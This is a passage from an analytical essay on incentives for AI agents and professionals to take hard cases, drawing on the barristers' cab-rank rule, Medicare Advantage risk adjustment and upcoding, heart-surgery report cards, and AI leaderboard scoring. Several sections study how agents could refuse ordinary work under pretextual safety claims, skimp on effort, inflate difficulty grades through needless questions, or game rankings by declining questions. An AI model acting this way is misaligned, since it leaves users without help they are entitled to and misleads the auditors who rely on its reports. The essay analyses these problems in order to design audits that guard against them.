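"No time" is the weakest of the barrister's exceptions when an agent uses it, because a deployer can start another copy. Computing power can still run short. When Anthropic cut Windsurf off, a spokesperson spoke of prioritizing capacity for lasting partnerships, which suggests that a shortage leaves a company free to choose whom it serves. A good answer, taken from the guaranteed-issue rule, is to require a deployer that says its agent is full to close the service to easy requests as well.

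Cost is a better reason than time for limiting work on a case. Suppose tests show that five cents of computing solves 10% of long rent disputes, 25 cents solves 40%, and a dollar solves 43%. Nobody should expect a deployer to spend a dollar on every case. But if the deployer could choose its own limit, it would choose six cents and exclude the long disputes without saying so. The limit has to come from test results like these, at the point where more spending stops helping much, which here is about 25 cents.

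A deployer could also avoid hard cases by quoting too high a price, as a clerk can by raising a barrister's fee. Published prices would prevent it from raising the quote for an unwelcome customer. Barristers also lose the fee exception if they fail to make or answer a fee proposal within a reasonable time, according to the Bar Council's *Refusing work on basis of fees* (2017). An agent should likewise have to raise its objection early, before a tenant has spent an evening uploading documents.

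An auditor can test an agent's competence by rerunning cases, but the exception is hard to define. A hard case is one that may well fail, so an exception for cases that the agent "is unlikely to resolve" would abolish the duty. The exception should instead depend on whether an attempt would leave the person worse off. An agent with a 30% chance of success should try if the person would otherwise get no help and failure would do no damage. It should step aside if a caseworker with a 60% chance is free this week, or if a badly drafted claim would forfeit the tenant's right to bring another.

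Conflicts of interest still arise with AI agents, but in a different form. A barrister cannot forget what one client said before acting for the other side, whereas two instances of a model need not share any memory. The same service might therefore advise both the landlord and the tenant in a dispute if it kept their files apart. If it can't keep them apart, it has a real reason to decline one of them.

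A duty to serve must include an exception for illegal requests, but the exception is only as clear as the law behind it. Goodwin's *EMTALA, Abortion Restrictions, and Potential Increased Enforcement* (2026) describes hospitals facing a conflict between a federal duty to stabilize pregnant patients and state restrictions on abortion, which the courts have yet to resolve. A deployer that operates in several countries could face similar conflicts, so the clause should specify which country's law applies.

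Safety is the exception most open to abuse. An auditor can check a capacity claim against server records and a competence claim against test results, but a claim of danger rests on judgment, and people hesitate to overrule it. Barristers have no equivalent exception, since the cab-rank rule forbids them to refuse a case because they find it objectionable, but agents need one. The deployer should have to publish a list of hazards, and the agent should have to name the entry that applies when it refuses a task as unsafe. Auditors can then give the agent tasks that pose the same hazard but differ in length, and check whether it tends to call the longer ones unsafe.

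Under the rules on credit risk, barristers must consider alternatives, such as payment in advance, before they refuse a solicitor as a bad risk. Similarly, an agent that sees a hazard in part of a request should have to consider doing the rest. If a tenant asks for a complaint to the landlord's regulator and also for the landlord's home address, the agent can write the complaint even if it withholds the address.

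### A model clause

The draft below binds the deployer, because the deployer writes the routing rules and can pay staff to take over a case. The deployer would need a separate contract with the developer to deal with refusals that come from training.

1. *Scope.* The deployer must publish the subjects that its agent handles. It may leave out a subject, but may not leave out requests because of their likely cost, length or chance of success. This clause applies to every request on a published subject that reaches the service, including requests that a filter or routing rule diverts.
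2. *Exceptions.* The agent must accept each such request unless:
   - (a) helping would be unlawful or would create a hazard on the deployer's published list, and the agent cannot safely do part of the task;
   - (b) earlier tests show that an attempt would probably leave the person worse off than the other help available to them;
   - (c) the service already acts for the other side and cannot keep the files apart; or
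   - (d) the service is full, in which case it must accept no new requests of any kind until it has room.
3. *Reasons.* An agent that declines must promptly tell the person so and name the exception. The deployer may not rely on a different exception later.
4. *Burden of proof.* The deployer must prove the exception from records that date from the refusal. For a hazard, it need only show that the agent had reasonable grounds. A refusal without a record is a breach.
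5. *Minimum effort.* The agent must put into each case the effort that independent tests show cases of that kind need. It may stop sooner if it has solved the problem, needs an answer from the person, or finds that continuing would do harm, and it must tell the person which.
6. *Handover.* If the agent declines under 2(b), (c) or (d), or tries and fails, the deployer must offer to pass the case and the work so far to someone able to help. The deployer remains responsible until that person accepts the case.

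The main departure from the cab-rank rule is the burden of proof. Under that rule, a disappointed client would have to show that the barrister had space in their diary, whereas item 4 requires the deployer to produce the server records. The standard for hazards is deliberately lenient, because a deployer that risked a fine whenever its agent wrongly suspected a forgery would train the agent to suspect fewer forgeries.

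At present, the furniture shop can count a damage claim as handed over once it opens a ticket, even if nobody reads the ticket for three weeks. Item 6 would keep the shop responsible for the claim until a member of staff took it up, and an auditor could measure the delay.

The weakest point is the word "subjects", because a deployer might publish "simple rent disputes" as a subject and so still exclude hard cases. A regulator could prevent this by writing the list of subjects for each industry and letting deployers choose from it.

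### The objection that compelled service is bad service

One objection to a duty to serve is that people who must take a case they don't want may do it badly, and the EMTALA record supports this. In 75% of the settlements in the 2002–15 review, the allegations included a failure to screen the patient. Some of those patients got no examination, and others got a poor one. HHS-OIG's *West Tennessee Healthcare Agreed to Pay $340,000* (2026) describes a patient who came to an emergency department in March 2024 hearing voices. The doctor did not do a full neurological examination or assess the risk of suicide, and the hospital discharged the patient with a blood pressure of 209/181. A count of accepted patients would have included this one as served, despite the poor care.

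In the example at the start, too, the provider skimped when the penalty applied only to refusal. Proper service would be the provider's best option there only if the expected penalty exceeded 2.4 for refusing and 1.2 for skimping, so the clause needs to set a minimum level of effort as well as a duty to accept.

An agent's effort is easier to check than a doctor's, because its logs record how many steps it took and what it looked up. But the logs don't show whether those steps were useful, and an agent under a minimum-effort rule could learn to add useless ones, such as reading the tenancy agreement four times. The auditor should therefore compare the agent's success rate on hard cases with the same model's rate in tests, and treat a large shortfall as skimping even if the log records many steps.

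Unsafe help is a more serious worry for agents than for barristers. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested already tended to attempt too much, and a duty to serve would encourage this. Item 5 therefore lets an agent stop and explain that the records contradict each other. The deployer should still test whether agents refuse when they should, both before and after the duty takes effect.

Finally, a duty to serve may lead providers to leave. In 2013, the Legal Services Board criticized the barristers' regulator for not applying the cab-rank rule to clients who come directly, without a solicitor. Legal Futures' *Fresh cab-rank rule row as LSB approves public access reforms* quotes the Board's view that this undermined the argument from access to justice. But when the regulator later consulted on its rules for this work, every respondent agreed that extending the duty could lead barristers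 to stop taking direct clients, according to Legal Futures' *“Complete backing” for not extending cab-rank rule to public access work*. Some also feared pressure to take cases without merit. Their agreement is weaker evidence if most of them were barristers, but the Legal Services Consumer Panel, which speaks for clients, also saw a risk in extending the rule.

A furniture shop that disliked the clause could switch its agent off or limit it to questions about opening hours. The loss would be modest, since the shop would still have to deal with its customers. The risk is greater when a charity uses a small grant to run a free assistant for tenants, who may have nowhere else to go. A public benefits office that has replaced its telephone line with an agent cannot leave the market, and its users cannot go to a competitor, so it would be a sensible place to try the clause first.

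## Adjusting payment for difficulty

A duty to serve penalizes refusing a hard case but doesn't make the case more attractive. The alternative is to pay more for hard cases. Health insurers that must accept every applicant already receive more for members who are likely to be ill. The largest American scheme is Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover people who would otherwise use traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare is the public insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects payments of $615 billion this year.

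### From diagnosis to payment

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, uses the bills it pays for patients in traditional Medicare to estimate how much each diagnosis recorded in one year adds to a patient's cost in the next. *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level* (Johnson, 2026) gives the example of a 74-year-old woman. Her age and sex predict a cost of $4,170 a year, diabetes with chronic complications adds $1,753, and vascular disease with complications adds $4,804. Dividing the total of $10,727 by the average cost of $10,558 gives her a risk score of 1.016.

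CMS then multiplies the insurer's base rate by the score, as MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024) explains. At a base rate of $900 a month, the insurer would receive $914 for this woman. If nobody had recorded her vascular disease, her score would be 0.561 and the insurer would receive $505.

In some countries, such as Switzerland and the Netherlands, a fund moves money between insurers instead. Suppose two insurers of equal size both charge $500 a month, and their members have average scores of 0.8 and 1.2. Each month, the fund would move $100 per member from the insurer with the healthier members to the other.

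The last step is an audit, in which CMS asks insurers for the medical records behind a sample of diagnoses and reclaims money where the records do not support them.

### Selection on what the formula misses

Before 2004, Medicare's payments to private insurers depended mainly on facts such as age and sex, which explained about 1% of the variation in people's costs. CMS then added some 70 groups of diagnoses, which raised the figure to 11%. According to research cited in *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014), insurers can probably predict at least 20% to 25% of the variation. They could therefore still look for members who would cost less than the formula predicted.

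Brown and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of people: healthy people, people whose cancer is in remission and people having chemotherapy. An insurer can attract a particular type through advertising or extra benefits, at a cost of 1 for healthy people and 2 for either group of cancer patients. Without risk adjustment, the government pays the average cost of 8 for each person. With it, the government pays 5 for a healthy person and 9.5 for anyone with a cancer diagnosis.

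| Type | Medical cost | Insurer's profit without risk adjustment | Insurer's profit with risk adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Chemotherapy | 13 | −7 | −5.5 |

Risk adjustment leads the insurer to seek out people in remission instead of healthy people, while still avoiding those having chemotherapy. The government's overpayment per member rises from 3 to 3.5. Whether the overpayment rises or falls depends on how much costs vary among people with the same diagnosis. If the two cancer groups cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, it would fall to 2.5.

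Medicare data from 1994 to 2006 fitted the theory. After 2003, the people who switched to private plans had higher risk scores than earlier switchers, which closed about a third of the gap with people who stayed in traditional Medicare. But relative to what their scores predicted, their costs were over $1,200 a year lower than those of earlier switchers. Brown and colleagues found no evidence that overpayments fell on balance. However, they observed only about 1,500 switches and cite conflicting findings on whether this selection continued in 2007 and 2008.

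Costs vary most among the sickest people, so insurers have the most opportunity to select cheaper members within the sickest groups. An insurer that avoided the costliest tenth of members with a risk score of 2 would be overpaid by an average of more than $5,000 for each of the rest. The work AI agents must do probably also varies most among hard cases. Password resets all take about the same amount of work, but a damage claim may take two messages or three weeks.

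Insurers must offer the same plan to everyone in an area, so they can select members only through the plan's design and marketing. MedPAC says selection may arise partly from benefits that appeal less to people whose costs are underpredicted. Dialysis charges may be an example. In 2022, about 90% of members with kidney failure in the main types of plan had to pay 20% of the cost of dialysis, the most that the rules allow. The evidence that the charge is a deterrent is mixed. By 2023, Medicare's payments for these members exceeded their medical costs by 12%, which gave insurers a reason to welcome them.

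MedPAC estimates that favorable selection, meaning the enrollment of people who cost less than their risk scores predict, will add 11%, or $57 billion, to Medicare's spending on private plans in 2026. The estimate does not show how much of this selection insurers cause, since people who use little care whatever their health may simply prefer private plans.

### Upcoding and the audits

A formula that pays by diagnosis also rewards insurers for recording more diagnoses. Johnson compares two plans with identical members, one of which records enough extra diagnoses to raise its average score from 1.035 to 1.085. Medicare gives plans a rebate for bidding below a benchmark that rises with the score, and the extra diagnoses raise this rebate from $88 to $120 per member per month. The plan can spend the extra money on benefits that attract customers from the other plan.

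Some of the extra diagnoses are accurate, because doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to record everything, but others are upcoding. Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny* describes allegations of "one-way" reviews, in which insurers search medical records for diagnoses to add.

CMS has reduced the problem by changing the formula and by cutting every plan's scores by 5.9%. MedPAC expects scores in 2026 to be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare before the cut and 4% higher after it. It expects the remaining 4% to cost $22 billion. Including selection and a small offset, Medicare will spend 14% more on people in private plans than it would if they were in traditional Medicare, down from 21% in 2023.

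The industry disputes these figures. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the effect of coding at 1.5% to 2%. Even that would be worth roughly $8 billion to $11 billion a year, and that figure excludes selection, the larger part of MedPAC's estimate.

A uniform cut is also unfair to insurers that record diagnoses sparingly. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was less than the cut, while eight companies coded more than 20% above the level in traditional Medicare. Johnson lists alternatives, including larger cuts for companies that code more and removing diagnoses that leave room for discretion.

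Audits could target individual offenders, but they have recovered little. Mintz's *The RADV Odyssey* (2025) reports that CMS audited 37 contracts for 2007 and identified $13.7 million in overpayments among the members it sampled. A 2023 rule allowed CMS to extrapolate the errors in a sample to all the members it represents. If CMS sampled 200 members from a group of 20,000 and found an average overpayment of $500, the insurer would owe $100,000 without extrapolation and $10 million with it.

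The insurer Humana challenged the rule, and a federal court in Texas struck it down on September 25, 2025. According to Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 CMS final rule on RADV audits* (2025), the court ruled on procedure, not on the substance of the rule. The government appealed. At a hearing on October 5, 2026, the appeal judges seemed to doubt that CMS had followed the proper steps (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA*).

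On November 16 CMS proposed extrapolation again, for payments from 2018 onward. Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026) predicts a dispute over the proposal, partly because CMS would not adjust for errors in traditional Medicare's data. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026).

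The audits have continued. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026), CMS is auditing 2020 payments by sampling 35 to 200 members per contract from those whose scores seem most likely to fall on review. CMS expects to begin issuing findings for 2018 and 2019 by the end of this year. By then, an insurer that upcoded in 2018 will have kept the money for eight years. Even with extrapolation, it would have to return only the overpayment, so upcoding would still be profitable for an insurer that expected to escape some audits.

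### The price of a hard case

The decision rule from the first section gives the extra payment that a hard case needs. Let D be the provider's payoff from declining and s a supplement that it receives for taking the case, whether or not it succeeds. The provider breaks even when

pR − (1 − p)L − c + s = D,

so the supplement must be

s = D + c + (1 − p)L − pR.

In the earlier example, p = 0.3, R = 10, L = 2, c = 4 and D = 0, so s = 4 + 1.4 − 3 = 2.4. If the payer pays the supplement only on success, the provider collects it 30% of the time, so it must be s/p = 2.4/0.3 = 8. This raises the reward for success from 10 to 18. Either way, the payer spends an average of 2.4 per case on the supplement.

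For a professional with a full waiting room, D is 7.8 instead of 0, so the supplement would have to be 10.2 per case, or 34 if paid only on success.

The two ways of paying have different effects on skimping. In the earlier example, a provider could cut its effort from 4 to 1 and halve its chance of success to 0.15. Its payoffs, compared with 0 for declining, would be:

| Supplement | Full effort | Skimping |
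|---|---|---|
| None | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| 2.4 for every hard case | 0 | 1.2 |
| 8 on success | 0 | 0 |
| 9 on success | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Paying the provider for every hard case leads it to accept the case and then skimp on the work. If the provider instead receives a payment for success, full effort becomes its best choice once that payment exceeds 8.

However, paying on success strengthens the provider's incentive to pick the easier cases within a grade. Suppose that half of the cases graded "hard" have a 50% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, and that the provider can tell them apart but the payer cannot. If the payer pays 2.4 for every case, the provider gains an average of 2.4 on each of the more promising cases and loses an average of 2.4 on each of the others. If the payer instead pays 8 for each success, the average gain and loss both rise to 4. The provider would take the more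 promising half and leave the rest, like the insurers in Brown and colleagues' example.

If an auditor can verify effort, the payer can pay for every hard case and enforce a minimum level of effort. Otherwise, paying on success is safer, provided that the provider cannot turn cases away. In *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026) reach a related conclusion from contract theory, that payment should depend more on whichever is the clearer signal of effort, results or costs.

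They also point out that an agent's logs can measure a result precisely without showing who caused it. The furniture shop's agent may win a refund because it argued well or because the delivery firm admitted the damage. When causes are this mixed, they recommend paying partly for results and partly for work. Their model concerns consulting firms, and they have not tested it on agents that choose their cases.

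Difficulty-weighted prices for an AI service could follow the same arithmetic. If a vendor charges per resolution, a failure costs it little more than the computing, so its break-even price is roughly the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success (c/p). The figures below are invented.

| Request | Computing cost | Chance of success | Break-even price per resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | $0.05 | 90% | $0.06 |
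| Billing dispute | $0.25 | 40% | $0.63 |
| Complicated damage claim | $1.20 | 40% | $3.00 |

A uniform price of 99 cents would cover the billing dispute but not the damage claim. Some cases are not worth their break-even price. If the damage claim had a 1% chance of success, that price would be $120 per resolution, which may be more than the customer stands to gain. The definition of success also matters more as prices rise. If a vendor could bill for customers who gave up, it would have about three times as much reason to make them give up at $3 per resolution as at 99 cents.

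### Upcoding by an agent that grades its own cases

An agent that grades the difficulty of its own cases could collect the supplement without helping anyone with a hard case. If the payer adds 2.4 for every hard case, the agent gains 2.4 by marking an easy case as hard. If the payer instead adds 8 for each hard case that succeeds, the agent gains an average of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, because easy cases succeed 90% of the time. Paying on success discourages skimping better, but it triples the gain from upcoding.

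An agent could raise the difficulty grade without lying about it. If the grade depended on the length of the conversation, the agent could ask unnecessary questions. This could happen without anyone intending it, since a vendor that trained its model to maximize revenue might end up with one that finds complications in simple cases.

Someone other than the vendor should grade each request before the agent starts work, using facts that the vendor cannot easily change, such as the value of the order, the number of parties and the days since the return deadline. This resembles Johnson's suggestion to remove discretionary diagnoses. Independent grading prevents the agent from inflating grades, but predictions of difficulty are still weak, so a vendor could find many cases that are easier than their grades.

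Fixing prices in advance helps reduce hard-case avoidance only if the vendor also commits in advance to take the cases. If the agent can decline a case after seeing it and its price, it will take the hard cases with a 50% chance of success and leave those with a 10% chance. If the vendor has already agreed to take every case in the grade, its gains on the easier ones offset its losses on the harder ones. Setting the price list is still difficult because the vendor knows its computing costs and the customer usually does not. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos warn that sellers can profit from such private knowledge. Bids from competing vendors would limit the markup.

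Random assignment protects against selection and upcoding. A deployer with two vendors could randomly divide the requests in each grade between them and count any refusal as a failure. Neither vendor could then choose the easier cases. If the deployer also asked each vendor to grade its own cases, the shares of hard cases should be about the same. Suppose each vendor receives 1,000 requests, and one grades 35% of them as hard while the other grades 20%. The difference has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Regrading a sample would show whether one vendor was upcoding or the other was grading too low.

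Medicare cannot use random assignment because people choose their own insurers. MedPAC therefore has to estimate what members of private plans would have cost in traditional Medicare, which is one reason the industry can dispute its figures. A deployer with only one vendor could still use random assignment by sending a random share of requests to its own staff or to another model.

Where a vendor must supply the grades, the deployer needs to audit them and penalize false ones. If the deployer regrades one case in 20 and only takes back the supplement, upcoding remains profitable. To deter upcoding that gains the vendor 7.2 per case, the deployer must also charge a fine of more than 19 × 7.2, or about 137, for each false grade it finds. Extrapolating from a random sample would allow a much smaller fine. The deployer can avoid CMS's legal trouble by writing extrapolation into the contract from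 the start.

### Does the agent respond to the payment?

An insurer can respond to a higher payment by changing its benefits, advertising and network of doctors. An AI agent does not normally know what a conversation will earn, and has no use for the money. Telling it that damage claims now pay $3 might change its behavior, but only in the way any other instruction might.

The vendor responds to money and controls much of what determines whether the agent takes hard cases. It can allow more computing for damage claims or remove a rule that hands them over too early. If it also trains the model, it can reward the model for attempting these claims. A vendor that rents its model from a developer has less control, because the developer may earn the same per unit of computing whether the case is hard or easy. The supplement would then correct the vendor's rules but not any avoidance the model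 learned in training.

Difficulty-weighted pricing could make the vendor more willing to take hard cases, but it could also make the deployer less willing to send them. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays more for sick members but does not decide which insurer they join. The furniture shop, however, would both pay the higher price and write the routing rules. If a resolved damage claim costs $3 instead of 99 cents, the shop has more reason to send such claims to a slow queue, where some customers will give up and the shop will pay nothing.

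One solution is to charge deployers the same price for every resolution and even out vendors' payments through a shared fund, as Swiss insurers do. Vendors with easy cases would pay into the fund, and those with hard cases would draw from it. This would require an independent body to grade the cases and enough vendors to share a fund. A public benefits office or a tenants' charity could use a simpler arrangement, in which the ministry or foundation that already funds the service pays the supplement for hard cases. The office or charity would then pay no more for a four-year rent dispute than for a simple one.

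## Publishing success rates

Paying more for hard cases requires a payer willing to spend the money. Publishing results costs less and works through reputation, but it can also lead providers to avoid the cases most likely to worsen their figures. The best evidence on how these effects compare comes from heart surgery.

### The heart surgery report cards

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in these two states with those in the rest of the country, so that nationwide changes in heart care would cancel out. They judged how ill patients were mainly by how much hospital care each patient had needed in the year before.

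The study followed two groups of elderly patients. The first was about 970,000 people who had bypass surgery, a group surgeons could select. The second was 1.77 million people admitted with a heart attack. Hospitals could not choose these patients, because a heart attack is an emergency and patients are almost always treated where they first arrive.

After the report cards appeared, illness severity among bypass patients in the two states fell by 3.7% to 5.3% relative to bypass patients elsewhere, while heart attack patients showed no such decline. Surgeons operated on slightly more heart attack patients than before, but the entire increase was among people who had not been in hospital the previous year.

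Among sicker heart attack patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points relative to healthier patients, on a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, on a base of 5.5%. Hospitals also spent more on the sicker patients. The evidence on deaths was weaker. Deaths rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when the New York report cards took effect and did not change significantly under the other.

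The report cards also made each hospital's heart attack patients more alike in how ill they were, and led teaching hospitals to treat more of the sickest. This is a benefit if teaching hospitals are better at difficult cases, as Dranove and colleagues assumed. They concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, but limited this conclusion to the short run because their data covered at most the first four years. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might give up bypass surgery and others might improve.

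### Why other studies found fewer deaths

Other researchers judged publication much more favorably. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hannan, which found that the risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery in New York fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. Peterson compared New York with other states and found that publication lowered the 30-day death rate by 0.7 percentage points.

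Dranove and colleagues found a similar result in their own data when they looked only at bypass patients, whose one-year death rate fell by about one percentage point. Among all heart attack patients, the rate rose by about 0.45 percentage points, a result of borderline statistical significance. They concluded that deaths after bypass surgery had fallen because surgeons were operating on healthier people.

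Selection may not explain the whole improvement. Hannan found lower death rates among good, average and poor performers, and some poorly rated hospitals changed how they cared for patients. But death rates may also fall after publication as part of a wider trend. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, describes a reporting program in Cleveland, where deaths fell no faster than in the rest of the state.

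Surveys support the selection explanation. In one that Leivaditis and colleagues describe, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to perform a high-risk bypass than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta. Only the bypass counted in the published figures, so this comparison isolates the effect of publication better than asking surgeons whether they avoid sick patients.

Later research looked at percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), the artery-opening procedure in the British heart audit. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) cites a survey of cardiologists in New York and Massachusetts. Almost two-thirds admitted avoiding the procedure at least twice because a bad outcome would hurt their published results.

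Patients in cardiogenic shock are the most likely to worsen a doctor's results. In *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support*, Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues (2019) studied 13,043 hospital stays for shock between 2005 and 2011. Patients in New York and Massachusetts, which published results, had half the odds of receiving a device to support their circulation as patients in five nearby states that did not, and their odds of dying were 19% higher. However, death rates did not differ among patients whose shock followed a heart attack, so the evidence that doctors withheld treatment is stronger than the evidence that this led to more deaths.

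New York eventually left patients in shock out of its published results for coronary intervention. Doctors then treated more of these patients and fewer died, but the treatment rate stayed lower than in states that did not publish results. Singh and colleagues suggest one reason is that a reviewer may later decide a patient's shock was not severe enough to be excluded, which leaves the death on the doctor's record.

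Publishing results seems to have gone better in Britain. Kelham and colleagues describe their group's study of more than 120,000 coronary interventions in London from 2005 to 2015. Deaths within 30 days had been rising as patients became older and sicker. After Britain began publishing individual doctors' results in 2012, these deaths fell by 35%, with no sign that doctors were avoiding risky patients. The study compared London only with its own past, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Kelham and colleagues speculate that doctors in the National Health Service feel less pressure to change their behavior because they compete less for patients.

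Leivaditis and colleagues conclude that publication has brought modest improvements and that avoidance of risky patients is its best-documented side effect. They did not formally grade the studies, and many of the favorable studies counted only patients who had the procedure. The London results suggest that avoidance is not inevitable, but a lower death rate among treated patients is poor evidence that publication helped patients as a whole.

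### Who uses the tables

Patients seem to make little use of report cards. *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice* (Li, Chou and colleagues, 2021) examines how bypass patients in Pennsylvania chose among 184 surgeons between 2008 and 2017. Patients were more likely to choose a surgeon with at least four stars on a review website, but no more likely to choose one whose report card showed fewer deaths than expected. The estimate for report cards was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the stars had. Patients did tend to avoid surgeons with no report card score, usually those who had performed fewer than 30 bypasses in the period.

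The evidence on referring doctors is less direct. Dranove and colleagues cite a study in which highly rated surgeons and hospitals in New York gained market share. Referrals may explain some of that gain, since heart patients often reach a surgeon through a cardiologist. But Li and colleagues cite other research in which poorly rated providers lost only a few patients and highly rated ones did not always gain any.

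Surgeons changed whom they accepted even though few patients consulted the tables. A vendor of AI agents might similarly train or configure its agent to look good in a ranking that its users never read.

### Which causes of selection carry over to AI

Of the three reasons that surgeons have for selecting patients, fear of bad luck should matter least for AI agents. If failures are independent, the standard error of a published failure rate is

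√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true failure rate and n the number of cases. A surgeon with a 2% death rate and 150 patients has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a published rate of zero or 4% would not be surprising. For an agent with the same failure rate and a million cases, the standard error is 0.014 points, and its published rate would almost certainly lie between 1.95% and 2.05%.

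Failures of AI agents are not always independent, though. If a broken refund tool spoils 5,000 cases in one afternoon, the formula would treat that one fault as 5,000 independent failures. An agent that handles a million requests may also get only a few hundred hard cases in one subject.

Chance also affects success rates measured on a limited number of tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes a "winner's curse" in AI leaderboards, where the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability. Suppose 20 agents would each succeed at 60% of all possible tasks, and each attempts a different random sample of 500. The top score would average about 64%. With 2,000 tasks each, it would average about 62%, which fits the paper's finding that halving the exaggeration takes about four times as many tasks.

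Hidden difficulty remains a problem however many cases there are. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* (Waterworth, Soon and colleagues, 2008) covers all 382 patients referred to six surgeons at a Manchester hospital's clinic over a year. The surgeons turned down 49, about two-thirds of them as too risky. Many of the 49 had a low risk of death according to the standard formula, so the surgeons were relying on something the formula missed. An agent that reads a tenant's attachments before accepting the case has the same advantage over an auditor who grades the case's difficulty from a short description.

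Published death rates may also be a poor measure of a doctor's skill. *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI* cites evidence that deaths after coronary intervention rarely result from a complication of the procedure and mostly reflect how ill the patients were. An agent's failures may likewise depend more on missing documents or an uncooperative landlord than on how well it worked.

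A weak agent can still get a high published success rate by taking only easy cases. Suppose a good agent solves 99% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, while a poor agent solves 98% and 30%. If the poor agent takes only easy requests, its published rate is 98%. If a fifth of the good agent's requests are hard, its rate is about 91%. Risk adjustment would rank the good agent first, but a buyer who compared the two on easy requests alone would see a gap of only one point. A million cases would rule out chance as the cause of that gap, but would not reveal the 30-point gap on hard requests.

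### How leaderboards treat refusals

A model taking a test can also choose its cases by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a leaderboard based on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. It tells models that declining is better than answering wrongly. The main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Partly correct answers and refusals count as zero.

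This rule changed which model came first when the leaderboard began. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the most correct answers, each with 39% of all questions, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8 because it made fewer errors, despite getting 36% right. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that no model came close to declining everything, since even the one that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

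Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard has a separate ranking by hallucination rate, which is easier to win by refusing to answer. This rate is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. In an earlier 2026 edition, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is a tiny model that presumably knew few of the answers, and it seems to have won by declining nearly every question it could not answer.

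The October 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, again has different leaders on different measures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a main score of 46, so it must have answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and gave no full answer to the remaining 37%.

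The table rescores these results under other rules. Each correct answer earns one point, and partly correct answers count as refusals.

| Scoring rule, per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | A model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for errors | 68 | 59 | 0 |
| Error costs 0.5 | 57 | 56 | 0 |
| Error costs 1 (the leaderboard's rule) | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| Error costs 4 | −20 | 40 | 0 |
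| Error costs 1, refusal costs 0.5 | 41 | 36 | −50 |

Fable leads until the penalty for an error reaches about 0.54 points, after which Carbon leads. With a 4-point penalty, Fable scores lower than a model that refuses everything. If a refusal loses 0.5 points and an error loses 1 point, Fable leads again. These results assume the models would give the same answers under every scoring rule, but a model told about a 4-point penalty might refuse more often.

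This reversal also occurs with other models. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) rescored published results in the same way and found eight pairs of models whose ranking reversed. In one pair, a model with 16% accuracy outscored one with 39% once the penalty for an error exceeded about 0.83 points.

The right penalty depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before they answer, uses a penalty of 4. A model with a chance p of being right then scores an average of p − 4(1 − p) points when it answers, so answering raises its expected score only if p is above 80%. With no penalty, guessing always raises its expected score. A high penalty makes sense for an assistant that tells tenants the deadline for an appeal, because they could lose their home if the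 date is wrong. It makes less sense for one that searches for legal arguments that a lawyer will check.

Rankings of agents also depend on what counts as a refusal. Liu and colleagues counted it as a failure when an agent stopped without telling the user. When they rescored these silent stops as correct abstentions, the ranking of the 17 models shifted noticeably (rank correlation 0.81). Kimi K2.5, which stopped silently in 38% of the runs where it should have abstained, gained 24 points. The original rule seems better for users, since a tenant whose assistant stops without saying so doesn't know to look for help elsewhere.

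Vectara, which sells software for detecting errors in AI output, asks models to summarize more than 7,700 articles for its leaderboard and calculates each model's error rate only on the articles that the model agrees to summarize. The company points out that a model could lower its error rate by refusing difficult articles, so it also publishes the share that each model summarized. Its chart of the best 25 models includes only those that summarized at least 95%.

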